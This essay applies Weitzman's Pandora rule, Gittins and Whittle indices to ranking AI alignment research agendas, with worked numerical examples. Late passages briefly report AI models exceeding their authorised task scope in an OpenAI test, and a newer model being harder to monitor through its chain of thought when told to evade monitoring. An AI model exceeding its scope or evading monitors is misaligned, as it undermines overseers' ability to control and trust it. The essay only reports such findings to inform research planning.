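A research lead may gain something from an agenda even if the developer later adopts another. Weitzman noted that such gains could overturn Pandora's rule in extreme cases. The best first choice might be a cheap, low-risk project that provides modest benefits while the search for something better continues. For example, a simple monitoring tool that costs 1 and prevents 0.5 units of harm a quarter would be worth building before a two-year search, even if the developer discards it at the end.

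In *A More General Pandora Rule?*, Olszewski and Weber asked whether a more general index could handle payoffs that depend on everything the searcher finds. They considered payoffs for which a better result in one project never makes an improvement in another more valuable, which excludes complementary agendas. Their generalised reservation price is the smallest extra prize that would make stopping as good as opening one more box. Unlike Weitzman's price, it can depend on what the searcher has already found.

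Their answer is mostly negative. If this rule is to be optimal whatever the costs and odds, the payoff must have a special form:

total payoff = g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + h(best x),

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the results of the projects investigated. The function g gives a by-product that the searcher keeps from every project, and h gives the extra benefit from the best one. In that case Weitzman's original rule is enough. The lead subtracts each project's expected by-product from its cost and counts only h as its prize.

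The by-products can change when the lead should stop searching. Suppose the lead has a method worth 10, and the only remaining project costs 2.5 and has a 50% chance of producing a method worth 14. The expected improvement is 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is less than the cost, so the lead should stop. Now suppose a fifth of each method's value is a by-product, such as test data, that the lead keeps whether or not they use the method. The project's expected by-product is worth 1.4, which reduces its net cost to 1.1. The expected improvement in the other four-fifths is 0.5 × (11.2 − 8) = 1.6, which is more than the net cost, so the lead should continue.

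Olszewski and Weber don't rule out a generalised rule that works only for certain costs and odds, and they know of at least one such case that neither Weitzman's rule nor the Gittins theorem covers. But a lead can't assume that a new payoff will have a suitable index. The payoff above covers by-products that each project yields once, but not Weitzman's interim tool, whose benefit depends on how long the search lasts.

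### Several teams at once

An organisation with two teams can work on two agendas at once. The simplest extension of the index policy assigns the teams to the two agendas with the highest indices, but this can leave one team idle later. Suppose agendas X and Y each have one quarter of work left, worth 10, and agenda Z has two quarters left, worth 9 each. Each agenda can take only one team at a time, and γ = 0.9.

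| Quarter | Highest indices first | Z first, alongside X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X and Y: 20 | X and Z: 19 |
| 2 | Z: 9 | Y and Z: 19 |
| 3 | Z: 9 | Nothing left |
| Discounted total | 35.4 | 36.1 |

The loss is only about 2 per cent. Scully and Terenin cite several results showing that the index policy is approximately optimal for scheduling jobs on several servers when the aim is a low average delay. This suggests that parallel teams are not by themselves a strong reason to abandon the index, at least when they have many independent agendas to work on.

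Parallel search among Pandora's boxes saves time, but the searcher may pay for unnecessary investigations. If Weitzman's research department starts alpha and omega together, it spends 35 at once and can expect a net value of 55.9, slightly less than the 56.3 from starting with omega and developing alpha only if omega fails. But the parallel plan always finishes within two periods, whereas the sequential plan takes three if omega fails. Starting omega at once and alpha one period later is better than either plan, with an expected net value of 57.3. Both results still arrive by the end of the second period, but the department pays for alpha later.

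When agendas share an assumption, parallel work also gives up the chance to learn from one before paying for the other. Investigating A and B simultaneously would cost 7 for an even chance of 14, an expected gain of zero, whereas investigating them in sequence, starting with A, had an expected gain of 3. A funder who spreads money across many agendas to reduce risk may be making this mistake if the agendas all depend on the same untested premise.

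### The cost of changing agendas

The Gittins policy assumes that a team can pause one agenda and take up another with no switching cost. In practice, people have to learn new methods, and a paused agenda may lose its staff. Banks and Sundaram (1994), in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*, showed that when switching has a cost, no index computed for each agenda separately can always give an optimal policy.

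The full loss from leaving an agenda depends on whether the team will want to return to it. Suppose a team's present agenda yields 5 every quarter, and another would yield 6.5 for one quarter and then nothing. The second has the higher index. But if each switch loses 1 and γ is 0.9, moving there and back loses 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and gains only 1.5, so the team should stay. Whether the team would switch back depends on its present agenda, so no score for the new agenda alone can include the loss from the second switch.

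How long the advantage lasts therefore matters a lot. With the same switching cost, a rival agenda with a permanent advantage is worth moving to if it yields over 0.1 more a quarter, because an extra 0.1 a quarter forever is worth 1. A rival whose advantage lasts only one quarter has to yield at least 1.9 more. A reasonable rule of thumb is to stay with the present agenda after small changes in the ranking, and to move only for an advantage that seems likely to last.

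A one-off set-up cost is easier to handle. If a team has to buy equipment before starting an agenda but can return to the agenda later without paying again, the lead can treat the purchase as the agenda's first step, with a negative reward. The index remains optimal because the cost depends only on the agenda's own state.

### Studying one method while using another

In the bandit model, the team learns only about the agenda it is working on, and that agenda also provides the reward. AI developers can often learn about one agenda while getting the reward from another. For example, a developer might use one monitoring method in its products while its researchers study a different one.

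*Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation* (Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv, 2024) analyses this situation for two projects, each either good or bad. At every moment the decision-maker chooses one project to use and one to investigate, or divides the effort between them. Investigation sometimes produces conclusive news. When the two choices are completely separate, the decision-maker should use whichever project looks better now, since using a project teaches nothing. No index of the Gittins type gives the right choice of what to investigate.

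News is valuable only if it could change which project the decision-maker uses. The value of investigating one project therefore depends on the other. Suppose a developer can investigate one of two methods before choosing which to use. Method L is worth 8 if it works. Method H is worth 10 if it works, and it has a 0.3 chance of working. Investigation gives a definite answer 80 per cent of the time for L and 50 per cent of the time for H.

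| Chance that L works | Expected gain from investigating L | Expected gain from investigating H |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.42 |

When L's chance of working rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the developer should switch from investigating L to investigating H. Investigating L is now unlikely to bring bad news, and good news would not change the developer's decision. In the ordinary bandit model, the same improvement would raise L's index and strengthen the case for working on it.

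Lizzeri and colleagues also find that the best policy is persistent. While no news arrives, the decision-maker switches which project to investigate at most once if good and bad news arrive at different rates, and never if they arrive at the same rate. In the ordinary model with only good news, by contrast, the decision-maker eventually alternates between the two projects.

Separating investigation from use also removes a weakness of the Gittins policy, which can settle permanently on an inferior agenda. If the decision-maker can direct even a small share of investigation to a project that is not in use, the best policy eventually leads to the better project. A developer could therefore use the method that looks best today while reserving some research effort for the main alternative.

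## When the odds are unknown and results do not show the payoff

Both index rules take the probabilities as given, and for unlikely projects small errors in those probabilities can change the index a great deal. An all-or-nothing project has a reservation price of R − c/p, a formula that *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) also uses. With a prize of R = 100 and a cost of c = 1, the price depends on the chance of success as follows:

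| Chance of success (p) | Reservation price |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98 |
| 0.1 | 90 |
| 0.05 | 80 |
| 0.02 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 0 |

The price is most sensitive to errors in p near p = c/R, where the expected prize only just covers the cost. A lead who estimates p at 0.02 when it is really 0.01 gives a price of 50 to a project that is barely worth testing even for someone with nothing in hand. Estimating 0.5 when the truth is 0.1 is a much larger error, but it hardly changes the price.

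Past results rarely distinguish between such small probabilities. If 50 comparable projects had all failed, that would be strong evidence against a success rate of 0.1, which would produce 50 straight failures only about one time in 200. But the probability of 50 straight failures is 0.36 if the rate is 0.02 and 0.61 if it is 0.01, so the result favours the lower rate by less than two to one.

Projects with many possible outcomes have the same problem, because only outcomes above the reservation price affect that price. For an alignment agenda, these are the rare, very good outcomes. There is plenty of evidence about how often a team produces a paper or a usable tool, but no record of methods that kept AI systems far more capable than today's under control.

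### What expert surveys show

Expert judgement is the obvious substitute for a track record. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of AI safety and security work from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. The 53 respondents rated only the areas they knew, so few people rated any one area. The top-ranked area, on how abilities emerge as models grow, scored 5.00 for importance based on three ratings. O'Brien and colleagues warn that the results are only directional because the sample was modest and coverage was uneven.

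These ratings don't supply the numbers that an index needs. Raters judged tractability by whether $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances, and neither rating measures the probability of an exceptional result. O'Brien and colleagues ranked the areas by multiplying their average importance and tractability scores, which is closer to ranking by expected value than by reservation price. Raters considered eight areas important but not tractable on that budget, including work on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal information it holds internally. Such an area might rank much higher by reservation price if a cheap study could show early whether it would work.

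Experts disagree about how valuable success in alignment research would be. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The two clusters differ on how important AI safety is.

A lead who can't tell which camp is right should average the camps' probabilities of success, weighting each by how likely that camp is to be right. Suppose one camp gives the project in the table a 0.1 chance of success and the other gives it 0.001. If the camps are equally likely to be right, the average is about 0.05 and the reservation price is 80. A lead who instead averaged the camps' reservation prices, 90 and −900, would wrongly reject the project. So disagreement alone is no reason to reject a test that takes few resources. But the result depends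 on the weight given to the optimists, and if it were one in ten, the reservation price would be only 8.

### Why the top score is usually too high

Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest of them is probably too high. Suppose ten agendas all have p = 0.02, R = 100 and c = 1, so each has a true reservation price of 50. An evaluator doubles or halves each p, with equal chances, and so reports a price of either 75 or 0. The reported prices average 37.5, below the true price, but the highest will be 75 unless the evaluator halves all ten, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening.

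A lead who already has a method worth 60 should stop searching. If she believes the evaluator, she will instead keep testing agendas with a reported price of 75 until one succeeds. Each test costs 1 and has a 0.02 chance of improving on her method by 40, so she loses 0.2 on average each time.

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. A lead can correct for it by moving each estimate towards the average for agendas of its kind, and by moving the less reliable estimates further. Suppose true reservation prices vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 10. Agenda P has an estimated price of 80, with a standard error of 20, and agenda Q has an estimated price of 70, with a standard error of 5. If everything follows a normal distribution, the corrected estimates are

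P: 50 + 30 × 10²/(10² + 20²) = 56

Q: 50 + 20 × 10²/(10² + 5²) = 66

so Q should go first.

This correction assumes honest errors, but an advocate can raise an agenda's index just by claiming a wider spread of payoffs. If the expected prize pR stays fixed at m, the reservation price is R(1 − c/m), which grows in proportion to the claimed prize R. With m = 5 and c = 1, an even chance of 10 gives a price of 8, while a 1-in-200 chance of 1,000 gives a price of 800.

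The bolder claim is also harder to refute, because its advocate already expects the project to fail 199 times in 200. A lead could ask people outside the team to estimate R and p separately. She could also ask the team to predict an intermediate result that would be unlikely unless the agenda was going to work.

### What an error in the odds costs

A wrong reservation price may cause only a small loss. Suppose a lead has a method worth 40 and tests the earlier project because she thinks p is 0.02, when it is really 0.01. The price should have been 0 instead of 50, but the unnecessary test loses only 1 − 0.01 × 60 = 0.4 on average.

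For a single project, overestimating p can waste at most the cost of the test, but underestimating it can forgo the project's whole expected gain. If the true p is 0.1 and the lead thinks it is 0.005, she will reject a test with an expected net gain of 9 for someone with nothing in hand. This is a reason to run low-cost tests when p is uncertain, provided that failure does no harm.

Banihashem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pandora with Inaccurate Priors*, prove a general limit on how much a searcher loses by following Weitzman's rule with slightly wrong odds. She faces n independent boxes, each containing a reward between 0 and 1. If, for every box and reward level, her estimate of the probability that the box contains no more than that amount is wrong by at most ε, she loses at most a constant multiple of nε.

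The proof replaces the wrong distributions with the true ones, one box at a time. Raising one box's reward raises the searcher's payoff by at most the same amount, so each replacement changes the value of her policy by at most ε, and all n replacements change it by at most nε. The same bound holds for the policy that is best under the true odds. Her policy is at least as good as that one under the wrong odds, so it is worse by at most 2nε under the true odds.

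The limit grows in proportion to the largest prize. For ten agendas with prizes of up to 100 and probabilities that are wrong by at most 0.01, it is 2 × 10 × 0.01 × 100 = 20. That is somewhat reassuring to a lead who trusts her estimates to within a percentage point. The limit is much less useful if someone claims that one agenda's prize is a million, because it then rises to 200,000.

### Learning the odds during the search

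A searcher can also learn the odds while searching. In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild analysed a search for the lowest price by a shopper who doesn't know how prices are distributed and can't return to an earlier offer. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, lets the searcher return to earlier offers and choose among several kinds of box. Boxes of the same kind have the same unknown distribution of rewards, so when she opens one she learns about the rest of that kind but nothing about other kinds.

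In one of Adam's examples there are many red and many green boxes. Each costs 0.1 to open and holds either 1 or nothing. The searcher starts with success rates of 0.5 for red and 0.3 for green, which happen to be correct, but she is unsure of them and lowers them after each failure. If every box she opens is empty, her search goes like this:

| Failures so far (red, green) | Price of a red box | Price of a green box | Next step |
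|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.80 | 0.67 | Open red |
| 1, 0 | 0.60 | 0.67 | Open green |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 0.33 | Open red |
| 2, 1 | 0.40 | 0.33 | Open red |
| 3, 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 | Open green |
| 3, 2 | 0.20 | 0 | Open red |
| 4, 2 | 0 | 0 | Stop |

A searcher who was sure of the odds would keep opening red boxes until none were left. If the colours stand for two kinds of alignment project, a searcher who learns the odds along the way acts more like a sensible research lead, switching to the other kind after disappointing results and eventually giving up on both.

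Adam proves that recomputing the reservation prices after each result is optimal if the new price for boxes of that kind never exceeds the larger of the old price and the reward just found. All-or-nothing projects with the same prize meet this condition as long as failures lower the estimated success rate, because a failure then lowers the price, and after a success the price can't exceed the prize already found.

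The condition fails when a modest result reveals that a much larger one is within reach. Suppose a new kind of research has a 1-in-20 chance of being fertile. If it is fertile, each project costs 1 and yields 100 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 5. If it isn't, every project yields nothing. The first project has a reservation price of only 4, so a lead who already has a method worth 6 would not start. But a result of 5 would prove that the field was fertile and raise the price of the next project to 95. If there are plenty of projects to try, the first one is worth

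−1 + 0.01 × (100 − 6) + 0.04 × (95 − 6) = 3.5

more than stopping. The recomputed price misses this because it counts a first result of 5 only as a reward of 5. Pioneering work in alignment may well be like this, since a small demonstration can show that a whole line of research is possible.

### Rules that need no prior

The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule avoids priors altogether. It scores each arm by its average reward so far plus a bonus for having been tried little. For rewards between 0 and 1, a standard version of the score is

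average reward + √(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of times the team has tried the arm and t is the total number of periods so far.

This needs no guess about how good an agenda might be, but it does need rewards that the team can observe and averages that don't change, and it learns slowly. Suppose a team has divided 40 quarters among ten agendas. An agenda that it has tried four times gets a bonus of 1.36, which is more than the highest possible reward. Another agenda whose average reward is higher by 0.5 would have the same score after ten tries. So after ten years, the rule may still send the team back to agendas with poor records. (How UCB does in real laboratories is a separate question.)

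Researchers have also developed methods for Pandora's problem with unknown odds, mostly for a searcher who faces it many times. *Improved Regret and Contextual Linear Extension for Pandora's Box and Prophet Inequality* (2025) describes the basic version, in which the boxes' distributions stay the same from one search to the next and the searcher sees only the rewards in boxes she opens. For such a searcher, *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Monotone Stochastic Optimization under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (2026) gives a method whose total loss over T searches, compared with Weitzman's rule under the true odds, is at most about

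(C + U)√(nT),

ignoring a constant and a logarithmic factor. Here n is the number of boxes, C the cost of opening them all and U the largest possible reward. With ten boxes that cost 1 each and hold up to 100, it takes about 1,200 complete searches before this guarantees an average loss below 10.

Records of past projects could replace repeated searches. Beyhaghi and Cai report that, for n boxes, the number of records needed to come within ε of the best policy grows roughly as n/ε². Ten boxes and an error of a tenth of the largest reward would require about 1,000 records, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A drug company screening compounds might have that many, but an alignment funder doesn't, and it will make many of its choices only once.

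A third approach is to find a policy that does tolerably well whatever the odds are. *Pandora's Box Reopened* treats the search as a game against Nature, which may choose any distribution of rewards, including correlated ones. A lead who maximised her worst-case payoff would never test anything, since every box might be empty.

Minimising the largest possible regret gives very different advice. Regret here is the gap between the lead's expected payoff and that of someone who knew p. Suppose a lead with nothing in hand tests a single all-or-nothing project with probability q. Her regret is greatest at one of the two extremes, where it is qc if p = 0 and (1 − q)(R − c) if p = 1. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at q = 1 − c/R. For R = 100 and c = 1, she should therefore run the test with probability 0.99. She still needs to know R and c, so an advocate can influence her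 by exaggerating the prize.

### Noisy results and uninformative ones

All these methods assume that the searcher eventually sees the payoff, at least in part. Noisy results satisfy this assumption. Suppose an agenda has a 0.1 chance of producing a method that works. A trial gives a good result with probability 0.8 if the method works and 0.2 if it doesn't. One good result raises the chance that it works to 0.31, two raise it to 0.64 and three to 0.88. A Bayesian index can account for the noise by treating each trial as another stage. Noise makes the investigation longer and more expensive, but enough trials will settle the question.

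If a good result were equally likely whether or not the method worked, the method's chance of working would stay at 0.1 however many trials the team ran.

Many alignment experiments lie in between. They measure a proxy, such as whether a tool finds a planted flaw in a current model, and people disagree about what the proxy implies for more capable later systems. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, by Emmons and colleagues, is an example listed in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. Chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The finding would be less reassuring if later models could do the same tasks without writing out their reasoning, or became better at disguising it. Poor proxy results may also mislead, but a lab may reasonably act on them, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team did when it gave lower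 priority to sparse autoencoders after negative results on practical tasks.

Doubt about whether a proxy test tracks the payoff limits what we can learn by repeating the test. Suppose again that a method has a 0.1 chance of working, and that it has passed a proxy test so many times that nobody doubts it would pass again. If the proxy is valid, only methods that work can pass, but if it is invalid, 80 per cent of methods pass whether they work or not.

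| Chance that the proxy is valid, before the tests | Chance that the method works, after it passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.10 |

Someone who gave the proxy an even chance of being valid can never become more than 20 per cent confident in the method from this test alone. Researchers who differ on how likely the proxy is to be valid can therefore disagree about the agenda even if they accept all the same results.

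The doubt also lowers the index much more if the investigation can't resolve it. Suppose that in the project with R = 100, c = 1 and p = 0.1, a method that succeeds in the laboratory has a 0.3 chance of working in later systems. If the investigation reveals whether the method will work in later systems, the overall chance of success is 0.03 and the reservation price is 100 − 1/0.03 ≈ 67. If the investigation reveals only the laboratory result, a laboratory success is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30 on average, and the reservation price is 30 − 1/0.1 = 20.

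The expected net gain is 2 in both cases. The reservation prices differ because the searcher benefits from a spread of outcomes only when she can tell a good outcome from a bad one before choosing. A long shot whose success nobody could recognise therefore shouldn't get the high ranking that Weitzman's rule gives to long shots.

This also lets us account for false security. If adopting a method that later fails causes harm of 40, a laboratory success is worth only 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 40 = 2. The reservation price falls to −8, so the project is not worth investigating.

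Research on whether laboratory success carries over to later systems can be worthwhile even though it produces no new method. Suppose a method that succeeded in the laboratory has a 0.3 chance of working in later systems, and is worth 100 if it works and 0 if it fails. The lead also has a fallback worth 20. Without further study, she would adopt the method, for an average benefit of 30. If a study could show beforehand whether the method would work, she could use the fallback when it wouldn't, and her average benefit would be 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44. The study is therefore worth up to 14.

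### Adopting a method without knowing whether it works

A developer who adopts a method after testing only a proxy has, in effect, taken a box without opening it. Weitzman's rules forbid this, but in practice a developer can put an untested method into its next model. In *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, Doval (2017) analyses a searcher who may take a closed box and receive whatever it contains.

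In Doval's example, a student has offers from several schools. Visiting a school costs 0.25 and reveals how well it suits him, but he can also enrol without visiting.

| School | Possible values (probability) | Average | Reservation price | Backup value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (0.25), 2 (0.5), 5 (0.25) | 2.5 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 0 (0.5), 3 (0.5) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 (2/3), 1.5 (17/60), 10 (0.05) | 0.925 | 5 | 0.375 |

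The backup value b is the fallback at which he would be indifferent between visiting a school and enrolling there unseen. It solves

c = E[max(b − v, 0)],

where the right-hand side is the average loss that a visit would prevent by revealing that the school is worse than the fallback. If A is his only offer, he should enrol unseen when his fallback is below 2, visit when it is between 2 and 4, and take the fallback when it is above 4.

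Now suppose he has offers from A and B and a fallback of zero. If he had to visit a school before enrolling, he should start with A, which has the higher reservation price. This plan is worth 2.5625. The freedom to enrol unseen adds nothing to it, because B is too risky to choose without a visit. But he can now do better by starting with B. If B turns out to be worth 0, he enrols at A without paying for another visit. If B is worth 3, he visits A in case it is worth 5. This plan is worth

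−0.25 + 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × (−0.25 + 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 5) = 2.625.

With all three offers, he should visit C first and stop if it is worth 10. If C is worth 0, he is back in the previous situation and should visit B next. If C is worth 1.5, Doval's solution is to visit A next. Starting with A or B is equally good at that value, but if C were worth 1.6, starting with A would be strictly better, at 2.6375 against 2.625.

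This shows why no index can be optimal here. Schools A and B are in the same state whatever he found at C, so an index based on each school alone would always rank them the same way, but the best order depends on the result from C. Scully and Terenin trace the problem to the choice of action for a single box. In the ordinary model, if opening a box is better than some alternative, it is also better than any worse alternative. When inspection is optional, a worse alternative can make it better to take the box unopened.

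Beyhaghi and Cai report that finding the best policy is NP-hard, but its general form is simple. The searcher starts with a fixed order and a threshold for each box, and may later switch once to another order. The policy also specifies the only box she might take unopened. For any desired accuracy, a polynomial-time method can come that close to the best value.

A simpler approach is to decide in advance, for each box, whether to require an inspection before taking it. The best plan of this kind always achieves at least 80 per cent of the best possible value. In the example with A and B, it requires visits to both schools and achieves 98 per cent. The guarantee holds only if rewards are never negative, so a developer can't rely on it if a method might do harm.

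The possibility of serious harm can actually make the problem easier. Doval proves that if the searcher's fallback is at least as high as every remaining backup value, the option to take a box unopened is worthless and Weitzman's rule is optimal from then on. For a method that works with probability p and does harm H if the developer adopts it and it fails, the backup value is

b = c/(1 − p) − H.

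Suppose a method has a 0.8 chance of yielding 10, does harm of 5 if it fails and costs 1 to test. Its backup value is 0, so a developer with a fallback worth more than 0 should never adopt it untested.

But the developer may not bear all of the harm. If it bears only 1 of the 5, its own backup value is 4. With a fallback worth 3, it would then prefer adopting the method untested, with an expected value of 7.8, to testing it first, with an expected value of 7.6. If we count the full harm, adopting the method untested is worth only 7, so testing would have been better.

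## When an agenda's value changes while it waits

Both index rules require stationary payoffs, meaning that an agenda's payoffs can change only while someone is working on it. The Gittins theorem therefore covers the arm in Kesselheim's example, which yields 1, then 10, then 1, provided that a team that leaves after the first quarter can return three years later and still get the 10.

An arm is restless if its state can change while nobody works on it. Suppose one quarter's work would complete either of two agendas. The frozen agenda is worth 10 whenever the team does it. The restless agenda is worth 8 this quarter and nothing afterwards, because the developer is about to retire the model it concerns. The Gittins indices are 10 and 8, so a team that follows them starts with the frozen agenda and gets a total of 10. With γ = 0.9, starting with the restless agenda gives 8 + 0.9 × 10 = 17.

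The usual substitute is Whittle's index, which Niño-Mora (2023), in *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*, describes as a subsidy for resting. It is the payment per period for leaving an agenda alone that would make a lead indifferent between doing so and working on it, given how the agenda changes in each case. For an agenda that doesn't change while it waits, this equals the Gittins index. Whittle's index is only a heuristic, and it doesn't exist for every restless arm. In the example, the indices are again 10 and 8, because they are calculated as if the subsidy were available for ever, although the team will have nothing else to do next quarter. Finding the best policy is PSPACE-hard even if every change is predictable, which is stronger evidence of intractability than NP-hardness. Whittle conjectured that his index would be nearly optimal with very many arms, but *Near-optimality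 for infinite-horizon restless bandits with many arms* (2022) cites a counterexample by Weber and Weiss. A funder with ten agendas couldn't rely on such a result anyway, because ten is too few.

The Gittins index is still optimal if all agendas' rewards and costs change at the same rate, whatever the team works on. For example, if the discount factor γ is 0.9 a quarter and all rewards and costs also shrink by 10 per cent a quarter, next quarter's count for 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 as much as this quarter's, and the index should be computed with γ = 0.81. If agendas change at different rates, the index can rank them in the wrong order.

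### How shelved alignment agendas change

Much alignment research studies particular models, which developers soon replace. OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its intended scope. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48 per cent of cases, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a developer's own result on one test, so it doesn't show that newer models no longer have the problem. But a team that had shelved a plan to study the behaviour would now have to find a test on which the new model still fails, or study the old model and hope the findings apply to newer ones.

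Research also becomes cheaper as AI systems do more of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Anthropic, August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents to search for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy, mostly in small language models. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, used it to train a model for about half an hour on a single chip, and checked the model's score. For all ten problems, the top method raised the original model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

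An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour to propose methods. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than one researcher's pay for eight hours. The $4 doesn't include the cost of the chips that trained the models. The agents' best methods beat the best human ideas on all seven problems for which people submitted ideas. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, while the humans closed 20 per cent.

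These figures don't measure how much cheaper a given result has become, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it is subject to the optimizer's curse. The savings are also uneven. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and they expect slower progress on failures that show up only in tasks lasting days. An agenda with good benchmarks may therefore become much cheaper while it waits, but scalable oversight may not.

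An agenda also loses value when its premise weakens. Monitoring a model's chain of thought depends on the written reasoning revealing what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor in this way than GPT-5.6 Sol, based largely on tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. Such a change may raise the value of agendas that don't rely on the premise.

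A restless agenda's score may go out of date, so it seems sensible to rescore the whole list whenever a new generation of models appears. One release may change many scores at once, which even Whittle's model doesn't allow for, because it assumes that arms change independently. But rescoring accounts only for changes that have already happened. In the example with payoffs of 10 and 8, both scores were up to date, and the team went wrong by ignoring a change it could foresee.

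### The value of waiting

A foreseeable change can also be a reason to delay. Suppose an agenda has an even chance of producing a method worth 10. Investigating it costs 4 this year but will cost only 1 next year, because AI systems will do most of the work. There is no discounting, and the lead has nothing to fall back on. The reservation price is 10 − 4/0.5 = 2, so under Pandora's rule the lead starts now and gains 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1 on average. Waiting a year would raise the average gain to 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.

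The lead might lose the opportunity in the meantime. The only specialist could leave, or time could run out altogether. If the probability of this is q, waiting is worth 4(1 − q), which is more than 1 unless q exceeds 75 per cent. In general, for an agenda worth starting now, the break-even probability is

saving in cost / next year's expected net gain,

which is 3/4 here. It falls quickly as the prize grows:

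| Prize | Expected gain from starting now | Expected gain from waiting, if the opportunity remains | Break-even chance of losing the opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 75% |
| 20 | 6 | 9 | 33% |
| 50 | 21 | 24 | 12.5% |
| 100 | 46 | 49 | 6% |

Waiting saves 3 in every row, but the lead risks losing more when the prize is larger. Waiting for cheaper research therefore makes most sense for marginal agendas, and the saving is a poor reason to delay an agenda whose success would matter a great deal.

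If the lead thinks the cost has only a one-in-five chance of falling to 1 and will otherwise stay at 4, the expected gain from waiting is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6. Starting now gains 1, so waiting is still better unless the chance of losing the opportunity exceeds 37.5 per cent. Waiting also delays any benefit from the method. If that delay reduced the prize from 10 to 4, waiting would be no better than starting now, even if the cost were certain to fall to 1.

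The argument for waiting weakens as the cost falls, though a lead could repeat it every year and never start. Suppose the cost drops again, from 1 next year to 0.25 the year after. Waiting a second year would save 0.75 and leave an expected gain of 4.75, so the break-even chance of losing the opportunity would be only 16 per cent.

Foreseeable savings can also change the order of agendas. Suppose the developer will use only one method, and the lead also has a dependable agenda that costs 1.5 in any year and is certain to produce a method worth 3. The reservation price of this agenda is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5.

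| Plan | Expected net gain |
|---|---|
| Long shot now, dependable agenda if it fails | 1.75 |
| Dependable agenda now, long shot next year | 4 |
| Nothing this year, long shot next year, dependable agenda if it fails | 4.75 |

Here the long shot is the agenda whose cost will fall. The first plan follows Pandora's rule and is the worst of the three. The best plan leaves the team idle for a year. Idling never helps in Weitzman's model, where costs don't depend on the date. It helps here only because a success with the long shot would make the dependable agenda unnecessary. If the developer could use both methods and their benefits added up, the team would lose nothing by working on the dependable agenda this year.

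This assumes that the saving comes from progress elsewhere. If an agenda becomes cheaper only because its own researchers build tools and gain practice, shelving it saves nothing. The team can also use the waiting time to prepare. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, AI agents find promising methods, and people then refine those methods. Building a benchmark now might therefore be worthwhile even if the search for methods is better left until next year.

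### Agendas that arrive later

New agendas may appear while the team works on the old ones. The index policy can then do badly if the team knows when a better one is coming, as in the earlier example of the agenda that yields 12 a quarter.

The index policy is still optimal if new options arrive at random and at a steady rate. Scully and Terenin state such a result for jobs in a queue, where the aim is to minimise the average time between a job's arrival and its completion. The time since the last arrival must not help predict the next one, and every batch of new jobs must come from the same distribution. The distribution of future arrivals is then the same at every moment, so the team has no reason to time its work around them. Niño-Mora credits Whittle with extending the ordinary bandit theorem to random arrivals.

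Alignment proposals probably don't arrive this steadily. The release of a new model may prompt a cluster of them on a date that the lead knows in advance, and a growing field produces more each year. For queues, Scully and Terenin report that a variant of the index policy guarantees an average completion time of at most twice the best possible, even under the worst pattern of arrivals. Completion time here is measured from the start of the whole process.

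New agendas can also grow out of old ones. In a branching bandit, each step on an arm replaces it with a random set of new arms, drawn from a distribution the lead knows. Several versions of this problem have an optimal index policy, provided the original arm's score includes what its descendants may be worth.

Suppose a pioneering project costs 2 and never yields a usable method itself, but has an even chance of opening up two follow-up projects. Each follow-up costs 1 and has an even chance of producing a method worth 10, and the developer needs only one method. A lead who scored the pioneering project by its own output would never start it. With the follow-ups included, the expected cost is 2 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.5) = 2.75 and the chance of success is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, so the index is

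10 − 2.75/0.375 ≈ 2.7.

If only one follow-up were possible, the index would be zero. Calculating the index requires probabilities for the number and quality of the follow-ups, and a general hope that the work will lead to useful results doesn't provide them.

### When to look for new agendas

A lead can also search for new agendas, for instance by issuing a call for proposals. Pavan and Fershtman (2020), in *Sequential Learning with Endogenous Consideration Sets*, give research and development as an example of dividing effort between known technologies and the search for new ones. In a later version, *Searching for “Arms”*, Fershtman and Pavan (2025) prove that search can have its own index. This is the highest rate of return, after search costs, that the lead could get from newly found agendas alone, by choosing well among them and searching again when that is best. It is optimal to search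 whenever this index exceeds that of every known agenda.

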